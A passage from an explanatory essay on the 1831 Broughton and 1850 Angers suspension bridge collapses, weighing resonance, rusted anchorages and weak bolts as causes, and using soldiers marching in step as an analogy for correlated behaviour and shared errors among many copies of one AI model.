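# The Broughton and Angers Bridge Collapses, and What Marching in Step Implies for Many Copies of One AI Model

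## What are resonance, marching in step and a copy of an AI model?

The Broughton and Angers bridge collapses were accidents in which suspension bridges fell under columns of soldiers. In April 1831, an iron chain bridge over the River Irwell at Broughton, near Manchester, gave way under about 70 men of the 60th Rifles returning from exercise. The river was low, and a contemporary newspaper report reprinted in Grace's Guide, *Broughton Suspension Bridge*, counted twenty injured and no dead. On 16 April 1850, a wire bridge over the River Maine at Angers, in western France, fell in a storm under a battalion of light infantry. The Association des Amis du Musée du Génie (2025) gives the death toll as 222 soldiers, or 226 by other counts, and two toll collectors.

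No single footstep could have harmed either bridge, so the accidents raise the question of what changes when many harmless actions happen at the same moment. This question now matters for artificial intelligence because a company can simultaneously run thousands of copies of a model it has trained, and those copies have a great deal in common.

### The parts of a suspension bridge

The roadway, or deck, of a suspension bridge hangs by vertical rods, called hangers, from the main chains or wire cables. These run from bank to bank in a shallow curve and pass over a tower at each end. The stretch that slopes down to the ground behind each tower is called the back-stay. It ends in the anchorage, a buried mass of masonry that holds the ends of the chains or cables.

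*Suspension Bridge, Broughton*, by Manchester Victorian Architects, reprints a description of the repaired Broughton bridge from Charles Stewart Drewry's *Memoir on Suspension Bridges* (1832), one of the first English books on suspension bridges. The deck was about 143 feet long and 18 feet wide. Four chains supported it, two on each side. Each chain was made of round iron rods, two inches thick and four and a half feet long, joined by links and bolts. The towers were cast-iron frames shaped like narrow pyramids, with bases about five feet square.

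When a man walks across a suspension bridge, his foot presses on the deck, the deck pulls down on the nearest hangers, and the hangers pull down on the chain. A chain can only pull along its own length, so it carries the load outward to the towers. At Broughton the chains hung from the tower tops on short links that could swing, which left the iron free to expand and contract. A swinging link can hold a chain up but can resist very little sideways pull, so the tower took the downward part of the load and the back-stay carried the sideways part to the anchorage.

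The flatter a chain hangs, the harder it pulls sideways on its supports, just as a washing line stretched nearly straight pulls hard on its posts even with one shirt on it. At Broughton, any load on the deck became a pull on a few pieces of iron at the anchorages. The chains dipped only twelve and a half feet in a span of 145 and a half, and for that curve Drewry put the pull at about 1.55 times the whole load. By his figures, sixty men weighed 4.8 tons standing still, so they added about 7.4 tons of pull at each end of the bridge.

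In France those pieces were often hidden. In lectures quoted by the Association des Amis du Musée du Génie, the engineer Jean Résal described how builders in the first half of the century ran the cable down a narrow sloping gallery and fixed its end in the masonry. They often filled the top of the gallery with quicklime to prevent rust. The lime generally failed, especially where river floods submerged the foundations, and nobody could inspect the buried wire.

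Builders accepted such arrangements because suspension bridges were cheap. *La construction des ponts sur la Loire et la Maine*, by the Archives départementales de Maine-et-Loire, explains that they allowed longer spans than ordinary bridges and needed fewer piers in the river bed. It also describes the first generation of French wire bridges as very light and notes that several had accidents. The technology was also new. Drewry believed that Europe's first iron suspension bridge was a footway little more than two feet wide over the River Tees, dating from about 1741, and he found no further public interest among English engineers until 1814. France got its first in 1825, thirteen years before the one at Angers.

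Light bridges of this kind were also flexible. A chain has no stiffness, so a weight in one place pulls it down there and makes it rise elsewhere, and a thin deck does little to resist. Captain Basil Hall, whose journal Drewry quotes, dismounted to cross a bridge of hide ropes in Chile that "waved up and down with our weight". Corporal Charles Duban, who was with the advance guard at Angers, remembered that the wire bridge swayed a good deal and that the men joked about it as they crossed.

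How much a bridge moves underfoot depends partly on how the people's weight compares with the bridge's. On one French army rope bridge described in Drewry's book, 120 infantrymen outweighed the ropes and tackle that carried them. The Broughton bridge was much heavier, at about 43 tons, but sixty men still made up a tenth of the total weight. On a stone arch of the same span, their weight would hardly matter.

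### Natural frequency, damping and resonance

A child's swing that is pulled back, released and left alone moves back and forth at a rate that depends on the length of the ropes and hardly at all on the weight of the child. That rate is its natural frequency. A bridge has several natural frequencies, because its deck can bounce, sway from side to side or twist, each at its own rate. Stiffening a structure raises these frequencies, and adding weight without stiffness lowers them.

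If nobody pushes the swing, friction at the hooks and air drag take a little energy out of every pass until the seat hangs still. This loss of energy is called damping.

If someone pushes a swing gently each time it starts forward, every push adds to the motion left from earlier pushes, and the swing climbs even though no push is harder than the first. This growth is resonance. Pushes at some other rate help on one pass and hinder on the next, so the swing never gets far. The commission that the local prefect appointed after the Angers disaster used the same idea to explain how the deck's movements grew, saying that successive efforts add to the earlier ones and produce larger and larger effects. A 1957 paper by the engineer Bernard Renaud in *Bulletin du P.C.M*, the journal of the French state engineers for roads, bridges and mines, includes a long extract from the commission's report.

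Renaud also recalled that Painlevé, his professor of mechanics at the École Polytechnique, had taught that if blows keep time with a system's own oscillations, the movement can grow without limit, however weak the blows. This is true only without damping. On a real swing, the losses grow with the height, and the swing stops climbing once each pass loses as much energy as the push adds. With strong damping this happens early, so even perfectly timed pushes produce only a small movement. With weak damping the swing may go very high, or a hook may break first. Either way, the growth takes many pushes, so how long they go on matters.

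### Cadence and marching in step

Soldiers marching in step push down at regular intervals. Their cadence is the number of steps each takes per minute, so at a cadence of 120, each soldier puts a foot down twice a second.

People in an ordinary crowd walk at their own pace, so at any instant some feet are landing while others lift. Soldiers in step bring their feet down at the same moment. The total weight on the deck is no greater than in a crowd of the same size, but the deck receives a series of heavy blows with pauses between them. If the blows come at or near one of the deck's natural frequencies, they build up its motion, as a parent's timed pushes make a swing go higher.

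Armies had practical reasons for marching in step. The Roman military writer Vegetius thought nothing was more important, on the march or in the line of battle, than keeping ranks, and he warned that troops who moved in disorder were always in danger of defeat. European line infantry later fought in a few close ranks and fired together. Men that close together tread on each other's heels unless they all take steps of the same length at the same time. Drill trained them to do this, and drums and music gave them the beat. A separate order, to break step, told each man to walk at his own pace.

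### What a copy of an AI model is

The AI models that answer questions and write computer programs consist mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well, then usually adjusts them further to make its answers useful. The weights normally stay fixed when the model is in use.

A copy is one running instance of the model, meaning the model's weights processing one particular input. Running another copy doesn't require duplicating the weights. A single set in the memory of one group of machines can serve many people at once, and each of their conversations is a separate copy. Information passes between conversations only if someone builds a channel between them.

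Copies of a model produce different text mostly because their inputs differ. One copy may be given a contract and another a school essay. But two copies can also produce different text from identical inputs. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the weights and the text so far determine a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. The next step uses the text with that token added, so one different pick near the beginning can lead to quite different answers.

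Suppose that for some question, a model's weights give "yes" a probability of 70 per cent and "no" a probability of 30 per cent. If a hundred copies get the question, about seventy will answer yes, with chance determining which ones. Operators can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, which doesn't change the weights. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so all hundred copies would answer yes. Tiny numerical differences between runs can still occasionally change the answer when two tokens are almost equally likely.

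### Common source and shared medium

Many agents can come to act alike in two different ways. One is through a common source, such as a drumbeat, which requires no contact among the agents. Two companies of soldiers that hear the same drum will keep time with each other even if a wall stands between them, and the way they walk does not affect the drumbeat. The weights shared by all copies of an AI model are a common source, and so is an identical instruction that an operator gives to every copy.

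The men on a bridge deck feel its movement and also change it with their feet, whereas they only hear a drum. The deck is a shared medium, meaning something that all the agents act on and feel, and through which they influence one another.

The Angers commission thought this had happened in 1850. It reported that the lieutenant-colonel had ordered his men to break step before they went onto the bridge, which was already moving in the wind. Survivors said they had walked like drunken men, afraid of falling to one side and then the other. The commission judged that in trying to stay upright, the men had involuntarily matched their steps to the swaying. If so, the swaying set the rhythm of their steps, which then increased the swaying, without anyone beating time. Duban disagreed on the facts and blamed the lieutenant-colonel for not having the men break step. The mechanism is possible whichever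 account is correct.

For copies of an AI model, a shared medium might be a message board where they read and post, a set of files they all edit, or a market where they all trade. What one copy does there becomes part of the next copy's input.

Removing the contact between agents separates the two cases. If every soldier had his own bridge, the drum would still keep them in step, but any rhythm that came through the deck would disappear. If the copies lost their message board, any remaining similarity among them would have to come from their weights or from something similar in their inputs. A common source, such as a drum, also makes agents alike from the first step, whereas a medium, such as a bridge deck, takes time to work and usually has a stronger effect when more agents are on it. Both can operate at once, as when soldiers already marching in step come onto a flexible deck.

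Unlike a drum, which sets when each soldier steps, a model's weights determine what a copy is likely to do with a given input, but not when. For copies to act in lockstep, doing the same thing at the same time, something else has to trigger them all at once, such as a piece of news or a job scheduled to start on every machine at midnight.

Similar agents can make the same errors even when they don't act in lockstep. Correlation measures how far one agent's action or error predicts another's, from 0 for independent agents to 1 for identical ones. If a thousand copies of a model answer the same hundred questions and each gets one wrong, there are a thousand wrong answers in total, whether or not the errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, about ten copies get each question wrong, and the other 990 outvote them. If the errors are identical, all thousand copies get the same question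 wrong and the other ninety-nine right. Comparing the copies' answers would reveal the scattered errors but not the shared one, because every copy would give the same wrong answer.

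## What happened at Broughton in 1831, and why did the bridge fail?

Until 1826, the direct way across the Irwell between Pendleton and Lower Broughton was a ford. Its sands shifted, and according to an October 1825 Manchester Guardian notice cited in Manchester Victorian Architects, people had used it little in recent years. When the river flooded, they had to go a long way round. John Fitzgerald, a landowner with coal mines at Pendleton, paid for a suspension bridge close to the ford and charged a toll to recover his money. It had a span of about 145 feet and opened in 1826, the same year as Thomas Telford's much larger suspension bridge over the Menai Strait in Wales.

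Historians disagree about who designed the bridge. Some name Samuel Brown, a naval officer who built chain bridges, and others name Thomas Cheek Hewes, a Manchester millwright. The *Dictionary of Scottish Architects* lists the attribution to Brown as questionable. Drewry named no engineer for Broughton, although he might have been expected to know, since he dedicated his book to Brown, thanked him for information and credited him with the ironwork of a footbridge at Bath. He may not have known, or he may have preferred not to link a friend to a bridge that had recently fallen.

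Eaton Hodgkinson, a local engineer, had doubts about the bridge years before it collapsed. In *On the Chain Bridge at Broughton*, a paper read to the Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society on 8 February 1828, he calculated the bridge's strength and considered how it might fail. Hodgkinson worked with the Manchester engineer William Fairbairn on the design of iron beams, and Grace's Guide credits his improved beam section, published in 1830, with influencing much of nineteenth-century structural engineering.

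Hodgkinson worried that the stay-chains, or back-stays, were weak compared with the chains that held up the deck. A weak stay limits the load a bridge can carry, however strong the rest of it is. He wanted the chains rigorously tested, but nobody did this. Such tests were not unusual. Drewry records that the builders of the Hammersmith suspension bridge, which opened over the Thames in 1827, tested each chain bar at a pull of 45 tons.

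### The crossing

The soldiers had been exercising on Kersal Moor and were returning to their barracks in Regent Road, Salford. Lieutenant Percy Slingsby Fitzgerald, the bridge owner's son, commanded them. They reached the Broughton end at about a quarter past twelve.

The fullest account of the next minute comes from the Manchester Guardian of 16 April 1831. It reported that 74 men marched onto the bridge four abreast and felt the deck begin to vibrate in time with their steps. This amused them, and some started whistling a marching tune. The men began to "humour it by the manner in which they stepped", which made the deck move more. They could all hear the tune and feel the deck move, and both encouraged them to step together.

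The three officers in front had just reached the Pendleton bank, with the first men behind them, when there was a noise like an irregular volley of musketry. One of the iron towers at the Broughton end fell towards the bridge, tearing a large stone from the pier it was bolted to. That corner of the deck dropped 16 or 18 feet into the river. About forty men fell into the water or were caught in the railings and chains with their weapons and equipment.

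This is what one would expect when a back-stay lets go, because nothing then balances the main chain's pull on the tower towards the river. The other chains still held, so only a corner of the deck came down. The towers were made of iron plates joined by small screw bolts about 18 inches apart. The sound like irregular gunfire may have come from these bolts breaking one after another.

The water there was about two feet deep. The Lancaster Gazette of 23 April, reprinted by Grace's Guide, reported that six men were in hospital with broken limbs, some of whom might be disabled for life, and that fourteen others had cuts and bruises. It reported no deaths. Some later accounts say forty soldiers died, but that figure probably comes from the forty men who fell or became entangled.

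The early sources also give different dates for the accident. The Gazette dated it to "Monday the 11th", while Drewry, writing in 1832, gave 12 April. Most later accounts follow Drewry, including Bridgemeister, an online inventory of suspension bridges. But the evidence for the 11th is at least as old, and the Gazette's date is unlikely to be a simple misprint, because the 11th was a Monday.

The figures for the number of men are easier to reconcile. The Gazette gave about 70 officers and men and the Guardian 74, while Drewry gave 60 because he counted only those on the deck when it fell. He added that their line stretched nearly the whole length of the bridge, which doesn't fit easily with the Guardian's report that they marched four abreast. Sixty men in fours make fifteen rows, which would have to be almost ten feet apart to fill the 143-foot deck. In pairs, the rows would be about five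 feet apart, a more natural distance for marching men. The Gazette's description of the party as "filing across" also suggests a narrower column.

The Gazette's report mentions neither step nor vibration. The evidence that the men were in step comes from the Guardian, published four or five days after the accident, and from Drewry the following year. The two accounts agree, and the Guardian's details about the whistling and joking are specific enough to suggest that they came from someone who had been on the bridge.

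### The bolt that broke

Hodgkinson went to the site immediately after the accident and reported his findings in an appendix to his paper, dated October 1831. One of the chains had failed close to its buried end, where a construction mistake appeared to have weakened it.

According to Drewry, a bolt two inches thick joined the last link of the chain to an iron strap about three and a half inches broad at the anchorage, passing through both. One of these bolts snapped. Its broken face looked granular and crystalline, like cast iron, and people took this as a sign of bad metal. An account of the investigation in the *Philosophical Magazine* for 1831 also described the bolt as badly forged, and criticised the builders for relying on a single bolt when they could have used two. With only one, nothing else could hold the chain if the bolt broke.

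The fracture's appearance is weaker evidence of a bad bolt than it seemed at the time. Good wrought iron tends to tear slowly and leave a fibrous surface, but it can leave a crystalline one if it snaps suddenly. A sound bolt broken by a violent jerk might therefore have looked much like a bad one. The criticism of the design doesn't depend on how the fracture looked.

Drewry tried to work out how much the marching contributed to the failure. He estimated that the bridge and sixty men standing still weighed 48 tons, which produced a pull of 74.4 tons at each end, or 37.2 tons on each of two bolts, one on each side. He calculated that such a bolt, two inches thick and 3.75 inches long between its supports, would have broken at 68¾ tons if made of good iron. Since the bolt did break, he inferred that the men's simultaneous steps must have added about 30 tons to the pull on it.

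Sixty men standing still put less than four tons on each bolt, so their marching would have had to add about eight times that to produce the extra 30 tons. Resonance can multiply a force in this way, but nobody measured the 30 tons. Drewry got the figure by a subtraction that assumes the iron was good, although he had just reported that it was said to be bad.

If the bolt had only 54 per cent of the strength of a good one, sixty men standing still would have broken it. It can't have been much weaker than that for most of its life, because the empty bridge alone put about 33 tons on it, and the bridge stood for five years. By Drewry's method, then, the marching may have added anything from almost nothing to 30 tons.

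His division by two is also questionable. There were four chains, and he wrote that a bolt held the last link of each. If every chain had its own bolt, there were four at each end of the bridge, and each carried half as much as he supposed. The table applies his method to three loads under both readings. The full crowd is about 1,300 people, or one for every two square feet of deck, the density he used for the bridge at Bath.

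| Load on the deck | Pull on each bolt if there were two at each end | Pull on each bolt if there were four at each end |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 33 tons | 17 tons |
| Sixty men standing still | 37 tons | 19 tons |
| A full crowd standing still | 97 tons | 48 tons |

Drewry thought that a sound bolt of this size should never carry more than 18 tons, because repeated strains above that would gradually damage the iron. With two bolts at each end, the empty bridge alone put the load on each bolt well over his limit, and he concluded that ordinary traffic was constantly damaging them. With four bolts at each end, the load was just under the limit when the bridge was empty and just over it with sixty men on the bridge. But a sound bolt would then have needed about 50 extra tons to break it, so the iron must have been very bad or the marching extraordinarily violent.

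On either reading, the bolts were far weaker than the chains they held. Drewry estimated that bolts about three and a half inches thick would have matched the strength of the chains. Because a round bolt's resistance to bending grows with the cube of its thickness, a bolt of that size would have been more than five times as strong as the one that broke.

### Would the bridge have fallen anyway?

According to an anniversary article in the Manchester Evening News of 12 April 1975, the investigation concluded that vibration from the marching caused the bolt to fail when it did, but that the bolt would eventually have failed anyway. This has become the standard explanation, and its two claims need different evidence.

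The best evidence that the bridge was already defective dates from before the 60th Rifles marched across it. One of its cross bolts had started to bend and crack, and had apparently been replaced by April 1831. Hodgkinson also had doubts about the stay-chains before the accident, so he can't have formed those doubts to explain it.

The *Penny Cyclopaedia* noted in 1842 that several other bolts were bent but unbroken after the collapse. Ordinary traffic may have bent them over five years, as Drewry's reasoning would suggest, or they may have bent in a few seconds when a corner of the deck fell and the remaining chains took the load.

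Drewry's figures also support the idea that the bridge would eventually have failed. With two bolts at each end, about 730 people of average weight standing still would have broken even a sound bolt. A crowd that size was unlikely on a toll bridge on a normal day, but possible during a public event. With four bolts, even a full deck would not have broken a sound one. In both cases, a badly forged bolt would have broken under a lighter load.

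None of this shows when the bridge would have fallen without the soldiers. It had survived five years of carts and foot passengers and fell while sixty men were making the deck bounce, so it is hard to doubt that the marching determined when it failed. The claim that the bolt was bound to break is a judgement that can't be tested, because the soldiers broke it first.

The claim of resonance also goes beyond the evidence. The men felt the deck vibrate in time with their steps, but a deck vibrates at the rate of the pushes on it whether or not that rate is close to one of its natural frequencies. The vibration also grew when the men played up to it, which is better evidence, since men who "humour" a moving deck are probably adjusting their steps to suit its motion. But neither the newspapers nor Drewry recorded the men's cadence or the deck's natural frequency, so nobody can check whether they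 matched.

Any resonance would also have had little time to build up the motion. At thirty inches a step, the leading men needed fewer than sixty steps to cross, which takes about half a minute, and for the first part of that time only some of the men were on the deck.

A weak bolt and a strong vibration can both help explain the collapse. A bad bolt breaks under a smaller vibration than a good one, so the poorer the iron was, the less vibration the marching had to produce. Drewry used the accident to warn of the "imminent danger" of troops marching in step on suspension bridges, but his own calculations give an equally good reason to worry about bolts.

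### The repair and the warning about the Menai Bridge

The bridge was open again within four months. On 9 August 1831 the Chester Courant reported that the repairers had replaced the chain that gave way and removed the defective joints from the others, and that the bridge was now stronger than before. The repairers made no major change to the design. The owner evidently blamed the joint and thought a chain bridge of this design could still carry traffic.

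The bridge's owner did not trust it completely. Workmen propped the deck with temporary piles whenever a crowd was expected, particularly for the Manchester races. Racegoers do not march in step, so the props were a precaution against the weight or irregular movement of a large crowd.

The bridge lasted until the twentieth century, but it lost its traffic to free bridges nearby and was closed by 1906. Bridgemeister dates its replacement, a footbridge on the original abutments, to 1914. Manchester Victorian Architects gives 1924, and a Manchester Guardian report of the footbridge's opening in April of that year confirms the later date.

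Much of the public alarm in 1831 concerned other bridges. The army is said to have responded by ordering troops to break step when crossing them. In its report of the accident, the Manchester Guardian praised the Menai Bridge but warned that if a thousand men marched across it in close column and in regular step, "some terrific calamity would be very likely to happen". The newspaper reasoned that, because the bridge was so long, the vibration would become tremendous before the head of the column reached the far side.

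The Guardian was right that a longer crossing allows more time for a vibration to grow. The main span at Menai is about four times as long as the one at Broughton, so the leading men would take about 230 steps to cross it. But damping would eventually have stopped the growth, however long the march. A thousand men would also have been pushing a far heavier deck. The newspaper had no measurements of either effect, and its prediction was a guess from one accident on a small bridge with a bad bolt. Marching soldiers never brought down the Menai Bridge, although gales damaged its deck several times in its first fifteen years.

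## What happened at Angers in 1850, and were the soldiers in step?

Four days after the Angers bridge fell, the prefect of Maine-et-Loire appointed a commission of inquiry. Its members questioned the lieutenant-colonel, the toll-keeper and survivors, then dug down to the anchorages. They also handled the broken cables. The long extracts from their report in the P.C.M. bulletin give the fullest early account of the crossing.

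The engineers Joseph Chaley and Théodore Bordillon had built the bridge between 1835 and 1838. Structurae, an online engineering database, lists a main span of 102 metres, more than twice Broughton's. One wire cable on each side carried a deck about seven metres wide. Nobody seems to have thought the bridge was weak. In August 1843, according to Ville d'Angers' *Les grandes dates des berges de Maine*, the town set off fireworks from it for a visiting duke and duchess.

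### The crossing

The 11th Light Infantry was travelling from Rennes to Marseille to embark for Algeria. A few days earlier its second battalion had passed through Angers, where some of the men paraded the streets at night shouting for a democratic and social republic. The Minister of War ordered the battalion disbanded. The third battalion was therefore under some suspicion when it approached Angers on the morning of 16 April. Its commander, Lieutenant-Colonel Simonet, halted it in the woods outside the town and asked the men not to sing or shout. An aide-de-camp then brought word that the general would review them in the town and wanted no disorder. Policemen walked beside the column, and others waited at both ends of the bridge to hold back the crowd. The commission thought that keeping the crowd back saved many townspeople, who would otherwise have followed the soldiers onto the deck.

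The commissioners recorded all this because of a rumour that the men had been singing as they crossed, which could have given them a beat to march to. Simonet insisted they had kept their promise.

Heavy rain began as the battalion neared the river. The wind was already shaking the empty bridge, and people outside the toll office on the far bank could hear it creak. According to newspaper reports, a squadron of hussars had just crossed safely in the other direction.

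Simonet stopped short of the bridge to divide the column into smaller blocks called half-sections. The toll-keeper advised him, as he advised all troops, to break step and keep the blocks apart. Simonet gave the order and passed it to the officer leading the advance guard, and the officers behind him appear to have heard it too. The commissioners were less sure about the rear of the column, where the last sections might have missed the toll-keeper's warning and come on faster than the first. The toll-keeper told the commissioners he had cried out that the poor wretches were going to bring the bridge down.

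The men walked with their heads lowered against the rain. As the column stretched along the deck, it caught more wind and the swaying grew. One soldier saw a comrade fall over. Simonet, who was on horseback, later wrote that the floor rose and fell so much that he had trouble staying in the saddle.

The band had just reached the left bank, and the last half-section of the fourth company was stepping onto the bridge from the right, when the men still on the right bank heard a noise like a badly fired volley. Witnesses at Broughton had used almost the same comparison. At Angers the noise came from the wires of the upstream back-stay breaking inside the buried conduit of the anchorage. The cable dragged the cast-iron column it rested on into the river. About a second later the downstream back-stay broke at nearly the same point and fell among soldiers who had not yet reached the deck, injuring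 some. Nothing now held up the right-hand end of the bridge, so it fell. The cables on the left bank held, and the deck hung from that side at a slope too steep for the men to climb.

There were 487 people on the bridge, 483 from the battalion and four others, and the commission reported that 226 of them died. At Broughton a corner of the deck had fallen into two feet of water, but the Maine was six to eight metres deep, according to Corporal Duban, whose memoir the Association des Amis du Musée du Génie reprints. The men were wearing packs and had their bayonets fixed. Duban described bodies pierced by bayonets and others crushed by stone pillars that fell from the ends of the bridge. The wind made it hard to launch boats. Simonet came up beside his mare, and a captain dragged him to the side of the deck, where soldiers lifted him into a small boat.

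### How many died?

The higher death tolls mostly go back to the first few days. Newspapers reported that the earliest roll-call found 219 men missing, 33 bodies at the hospital and 30 wounded. The total, 282, is the number of men The Spectator called missing on 20 April 1850, when it estimated nearly 300 deaths, including townspeople. Some of the missing evidently turned up alive, but the figure of 300 had already spread. That spring, Alexandre Lédan used newspaper accounts to write and print a Breton ballad, *Recit eus ar maleur horrubl*, in which 300 soldiers drowned. It sold well enough to go through four printings.

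Duban put the battalion's loss even higher, at seven officers and about 380 men, which would be four-fifths of the soldiers the commission counted on the deck. A few lines earlier, he wrote only that more than 300 victims were beyond help. The commission's 226 is much more reliable, because Duban was recalling the event for a book published in 1896.

The smaller differences may come from whether people counted civilians. Ville d'Angers gives 225 victims, and the Association gives 222 soldiers. If the four outsiders on the deck all died, adding them to the 222 soldiers gives 226. Newspapers reported the bodies of a maidservant and two children among the dead. But the Association's two toll collectors don't fit this sum, so this is only a guess.

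### Did the men fall into step?

The commission said the sway grew because the deck had put the men back into a common rhythm after they had broken step.

When a deck tips to the right, a man puts his weight on his right foot to keep from falling, and when it tips back he shifts to his left. Several hundred soldiers were doing this at once. The commissioners reasoned that because the tipping affected them all in the same way, their feet would come down on the same side at about the same moment. The commissioners called the movement instinctive and thought it would have been dangerous to resist, because more men would have fallen.

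The idea is plausible, and engineers have since seen walkers do something like it on modern footbridges, but the commissioners were inferring it. They introduced it with the words "il est à croire" (there is reason to believe), and reserved "certain" for the fact that the swaying grew from the moment the soldiers went on until the bridge fell. That growth doesn't show that the men's steps were adding to the swaying. By the commission's own account, every extra man gave the wind more to push against, so the swaying might have grown even if all 483 soldiers had been standing still. Wind can also build up motion in a light deck with nobody on it. The Association mentions the suspension bridge at Tacoma Narrows in Washington State, which opened in July 1940 and broke apart four months later in a wind of 65 kilometres an hour.

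Falling into the deck's rhythm would also not have been enough to make the swaying worse. A foot adds energy to the motion if it presses on one side of the deck while that side is going down, and removes energy if that side is coming up. Men lurching towards the low side would tend to add energy, but men bracing early against the next tilt might remove some. The commissioners had no way of measuring this. They assumed that the soldiers' successive efforts added up, which is likely enough for people who said they walked as if drunk.

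### Simonet, Duban and the newspapers

Duban flatly contradicted the commission about the order. He wrote that Simonet had committed an unpardonable imprudence by letting his half-sections cross without spacing them and, above all, without breaking step. No other named member of the battalion makes such a charge as an eyewitness in the surviving accounts quoted here, so it matters how well placed Duban was to make it.

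He was one of the quartermaster corporals who had gone ahead that morning to fetch bread and arrange lodgings, so he had crossed the bridge before the main column reached it. He also wrote that the deck gave way at the end nearest the town, but the commission found the broken stumps of the cables on the opposite bank. He could still be right about the step, but the mistake suggests that his account of the crossing relies a good deal on what others told him, and perhaps on the version that was current in the army by the 1890s.

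Duban also complained that no regulation on the subject existed at the time, which is consistent with the commission's findings. Renaud agreed that the army had no precise instruction. The two toll collectors had orders to make troops break step on this bridge, but Simonet himself had no rule to follow, only a toll collector's advice.

On the day the prefect appointed the commission, the Spectator printed part of a letter from him in which he claimed that he "stopped the band and broke the regularity of the march, as is usual". He had just lost a large part of his battalion, so he had every reason to write this, whether or not it was true. But Duban, who blamed him, also wrote that the head of the column went onto the bridge with no drum or bugle sounding. Since Duban agreed with him on a point that helped his case, it is probably right that there was no music to keep the men in step.

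Just before Simonet's letter, The Spectator reported that the men had ignored repeated orders to break into sections and had marched in columns instead. This charge is about spacing rather than step, since a battalion could be out of step and still far too bunched. Judging by the commission's figures, any gaps the men kept seem to have made little difference, because 483 soldiers on a 102-metre deck is nearly five men per metre. Crowding alone could explain the toll-keeper's cry, which he might have shouted at men hurrying on too close together, even if none of them were in step.

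The Spectator also gave a different account of the collapse. It said that one of the iron columns gave way first, the men felt that side sinking and rushed to the other, and their extra weight snapped the chains. This is hard to reconcile with the commission's account, in which the two cables broke only about a second apart, too short a time for a crowd to cross a swaying deck. The newspaper's story probably arose because the first break was underground, and the first thing anyone on the bank could see was the column going over. The report was hasty in other ways too. It dated the recovery of 123 bodies to "the 16th, the day after the accident", but the accident happened on the 16th.

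The collapse quickly became political. On 18 April the authorities arrested the socialist writer Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, whose newspaper had blamed the government for the disaster. The president, Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, hurried to Angers. The Spectator reported that he was on his way by 20 April, and Lédan's ballad placed him at the funeral, although the Association dates his visit to 1851.

None of these early accounts simply attributes the collapse to soldiers marching in step. That explanation came later and became standard. In 1937 Renaud told an audience in Angers that they all knew, of course, that the bridge had collapsed because the 11th was marching in step, then spent the rest of his talk correcting that belief.

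The claim that the soldiers marched in step has even been attributed to the commission. In their 2013 teaching booklet, the Archives départementales de Maine-et-Loire list among the commission's findings that the troops set the bridge resonating by advancing "au pas cadencé", in cadence. The Association lists the same causes in almost the same words, but adds that Simonet was said to have ordered the men not to march in cadence, and asks whether they understood him in the storm. One list probably derives from the other, or both from a third, and the doubt was lost in copying. The shortest version is in the Bridge Owners' Forum's *Bridge Failure Database*, which gives the details as "Vibrations due to marching army". According to Structurae's entry, which is nearly as short but much closer to the commission's account, the men were out of step as ordered, the wind moved the deck, and the soldiers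 made matters worse as they tried to keep their balance.

The soldiers were probably not marching in step when they went onto the bridge, except perhaps for some at the rear who had not heard the order to break step. But they may well have been moving together by the time the cable broke. Nobody can now establish how many were, or for how long.

### The rust in the anchorage

From the outside the bridge had looked in excellent condition. The commissioners first examined the parts of the cables that had torn out of the ground and found rust on some of the wires. But sightseers had already handled, twisted and snapped the wires so much that nobody could judge how bad the damage had been. The commissioners therefore had the conduits opened as deep as possible to reach the stumps still inside.

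The builders had poured a liquid lime paste into the shafts around the cables. Lime is strongly alkaline, and iron embedded in it rusts very little as long as the lime stays tight against the metal. But the paste had shrunk and, in most places, come away from the conduit walls. Some cracks ran lengthwise along the walls, and others ran crosswise through the lime as far as the cables. The lime had formed a loose sheath around the cables instead of sticking to them, which the commissioners attributed to the cables' vibration. Each cable was a bundle of many thin wires, and the lime had never got into the small gaps between them, so most of the metal's surface was uncoated.

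The anchorages were below ground, in masonry that the river submerged whenever it rose. Water could reach the iron through the cracks, and the worst damage was beside them. Some wires there had rusted through. In places the commissioners could pull off pieces of rust a centimetre thick.

If the commissioners were right that vibration had loosened the lime, years of ordinary traffic and wind had contributed to the break, and rust and vibration were never entirely separate causes. Both back-stays had also stood in the same kind of lime and wet ground for the same number of years, so both had very probably decayed. When the upstream one broke, some of its load passed to the other, which was too weak to carry it and broke a second later. If the other had been sound, it might have held up one side of the deck long enough for some of the men to get off.

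### Renaud's argument

Renaud found the commission's report while investigating the stone bridge that the town had built to replace the fallen suspension bridge. The town completed the stone bridge in 1856, and by the 1930s its first pier was sinking by about a centimetre a year. While searching the archives for the cause, he also found letters by his great-grandfather, a senior government engineer who had overseen repairs after part of the stone bridge collapsed during construction in 1854. Renaud presented his reading of the report to the town's academy in February 1937.

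He accepted that the men had broken step, that the deck had then drawn them into a swaying, synchronised walk, and that this had put considerable extra force on the cables. But he argued that the engineers had allowed a margin of safety large enough to cover that force, so sound cables would have held. He concluded that rust was the true cause and the rhythm a secondary one, although the rhythm was what tradition had remembered.

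There is good support for this. The back-stays on the left bank held, although until the first cable broke they were pulling about as hard as those on the right, because the same two cables hung between them. The soldiers' weight was also modest for a bridge of that size. The deck covered about 730 square metres, which gave each person a square metre and a half. A tightly packed crowd, at the density Drewry used for a bridge at Bath from the same period as Broughton, would have been about eight times as heavy. Rusted anchorages could also bring bridges down without a battalion crossing. In lectures that the Association quotes, the engineer Jean Résal told his students that a cable corroded in this way would eventually break at the anchorage and the bridge would collapse, and that this had happened several times.

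Renaud stated as a fact that the load stayed within the margin of safety the designers had allowed. That is a reasonable belief about a bridge of this kind, but it is the weak point of his argument. He gave no figure for the margin or for the extra force, and nobody on the day measured how far the deck moved or how hard the cables pulled. A deck that moves enough to make several hundred men stagger may load its cables with much more than the men's weight.

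Renaud's own comparison with another bridge is also evidence against calling the rhythm accessory. He noted that the steel wires of a suspension bridge at Montjean, on the Loire, had rusted dangerously in only eight years because of bad workmanship where the cables were fixed at their ends. He attributed that bridge's survival to its very heavy deck, since the usual traffic added only a small percentage to the load the cables always carried. At Angers the deck was light, and the load changed a great deal when 487 people walked onto it in a gale. By Renaud's reasoning, the larger changes in load explain why the Angers bridge fell and the Montjean bridge did not.

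His argument works best as an explanation of why the bridge could not carry a load it had been built to carry. It doesn't explain why the cable broke at about half past eleven that morning, shortly after a squadron of cavalry had crossed safely. The battalion and the storm explain the timing, but we can't tell how much the men's weight, the wind that caught them and whatever rhythm they fell into each contributed, because all three increased together as the column moved out over the river.

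### The acceptance tests and the trial

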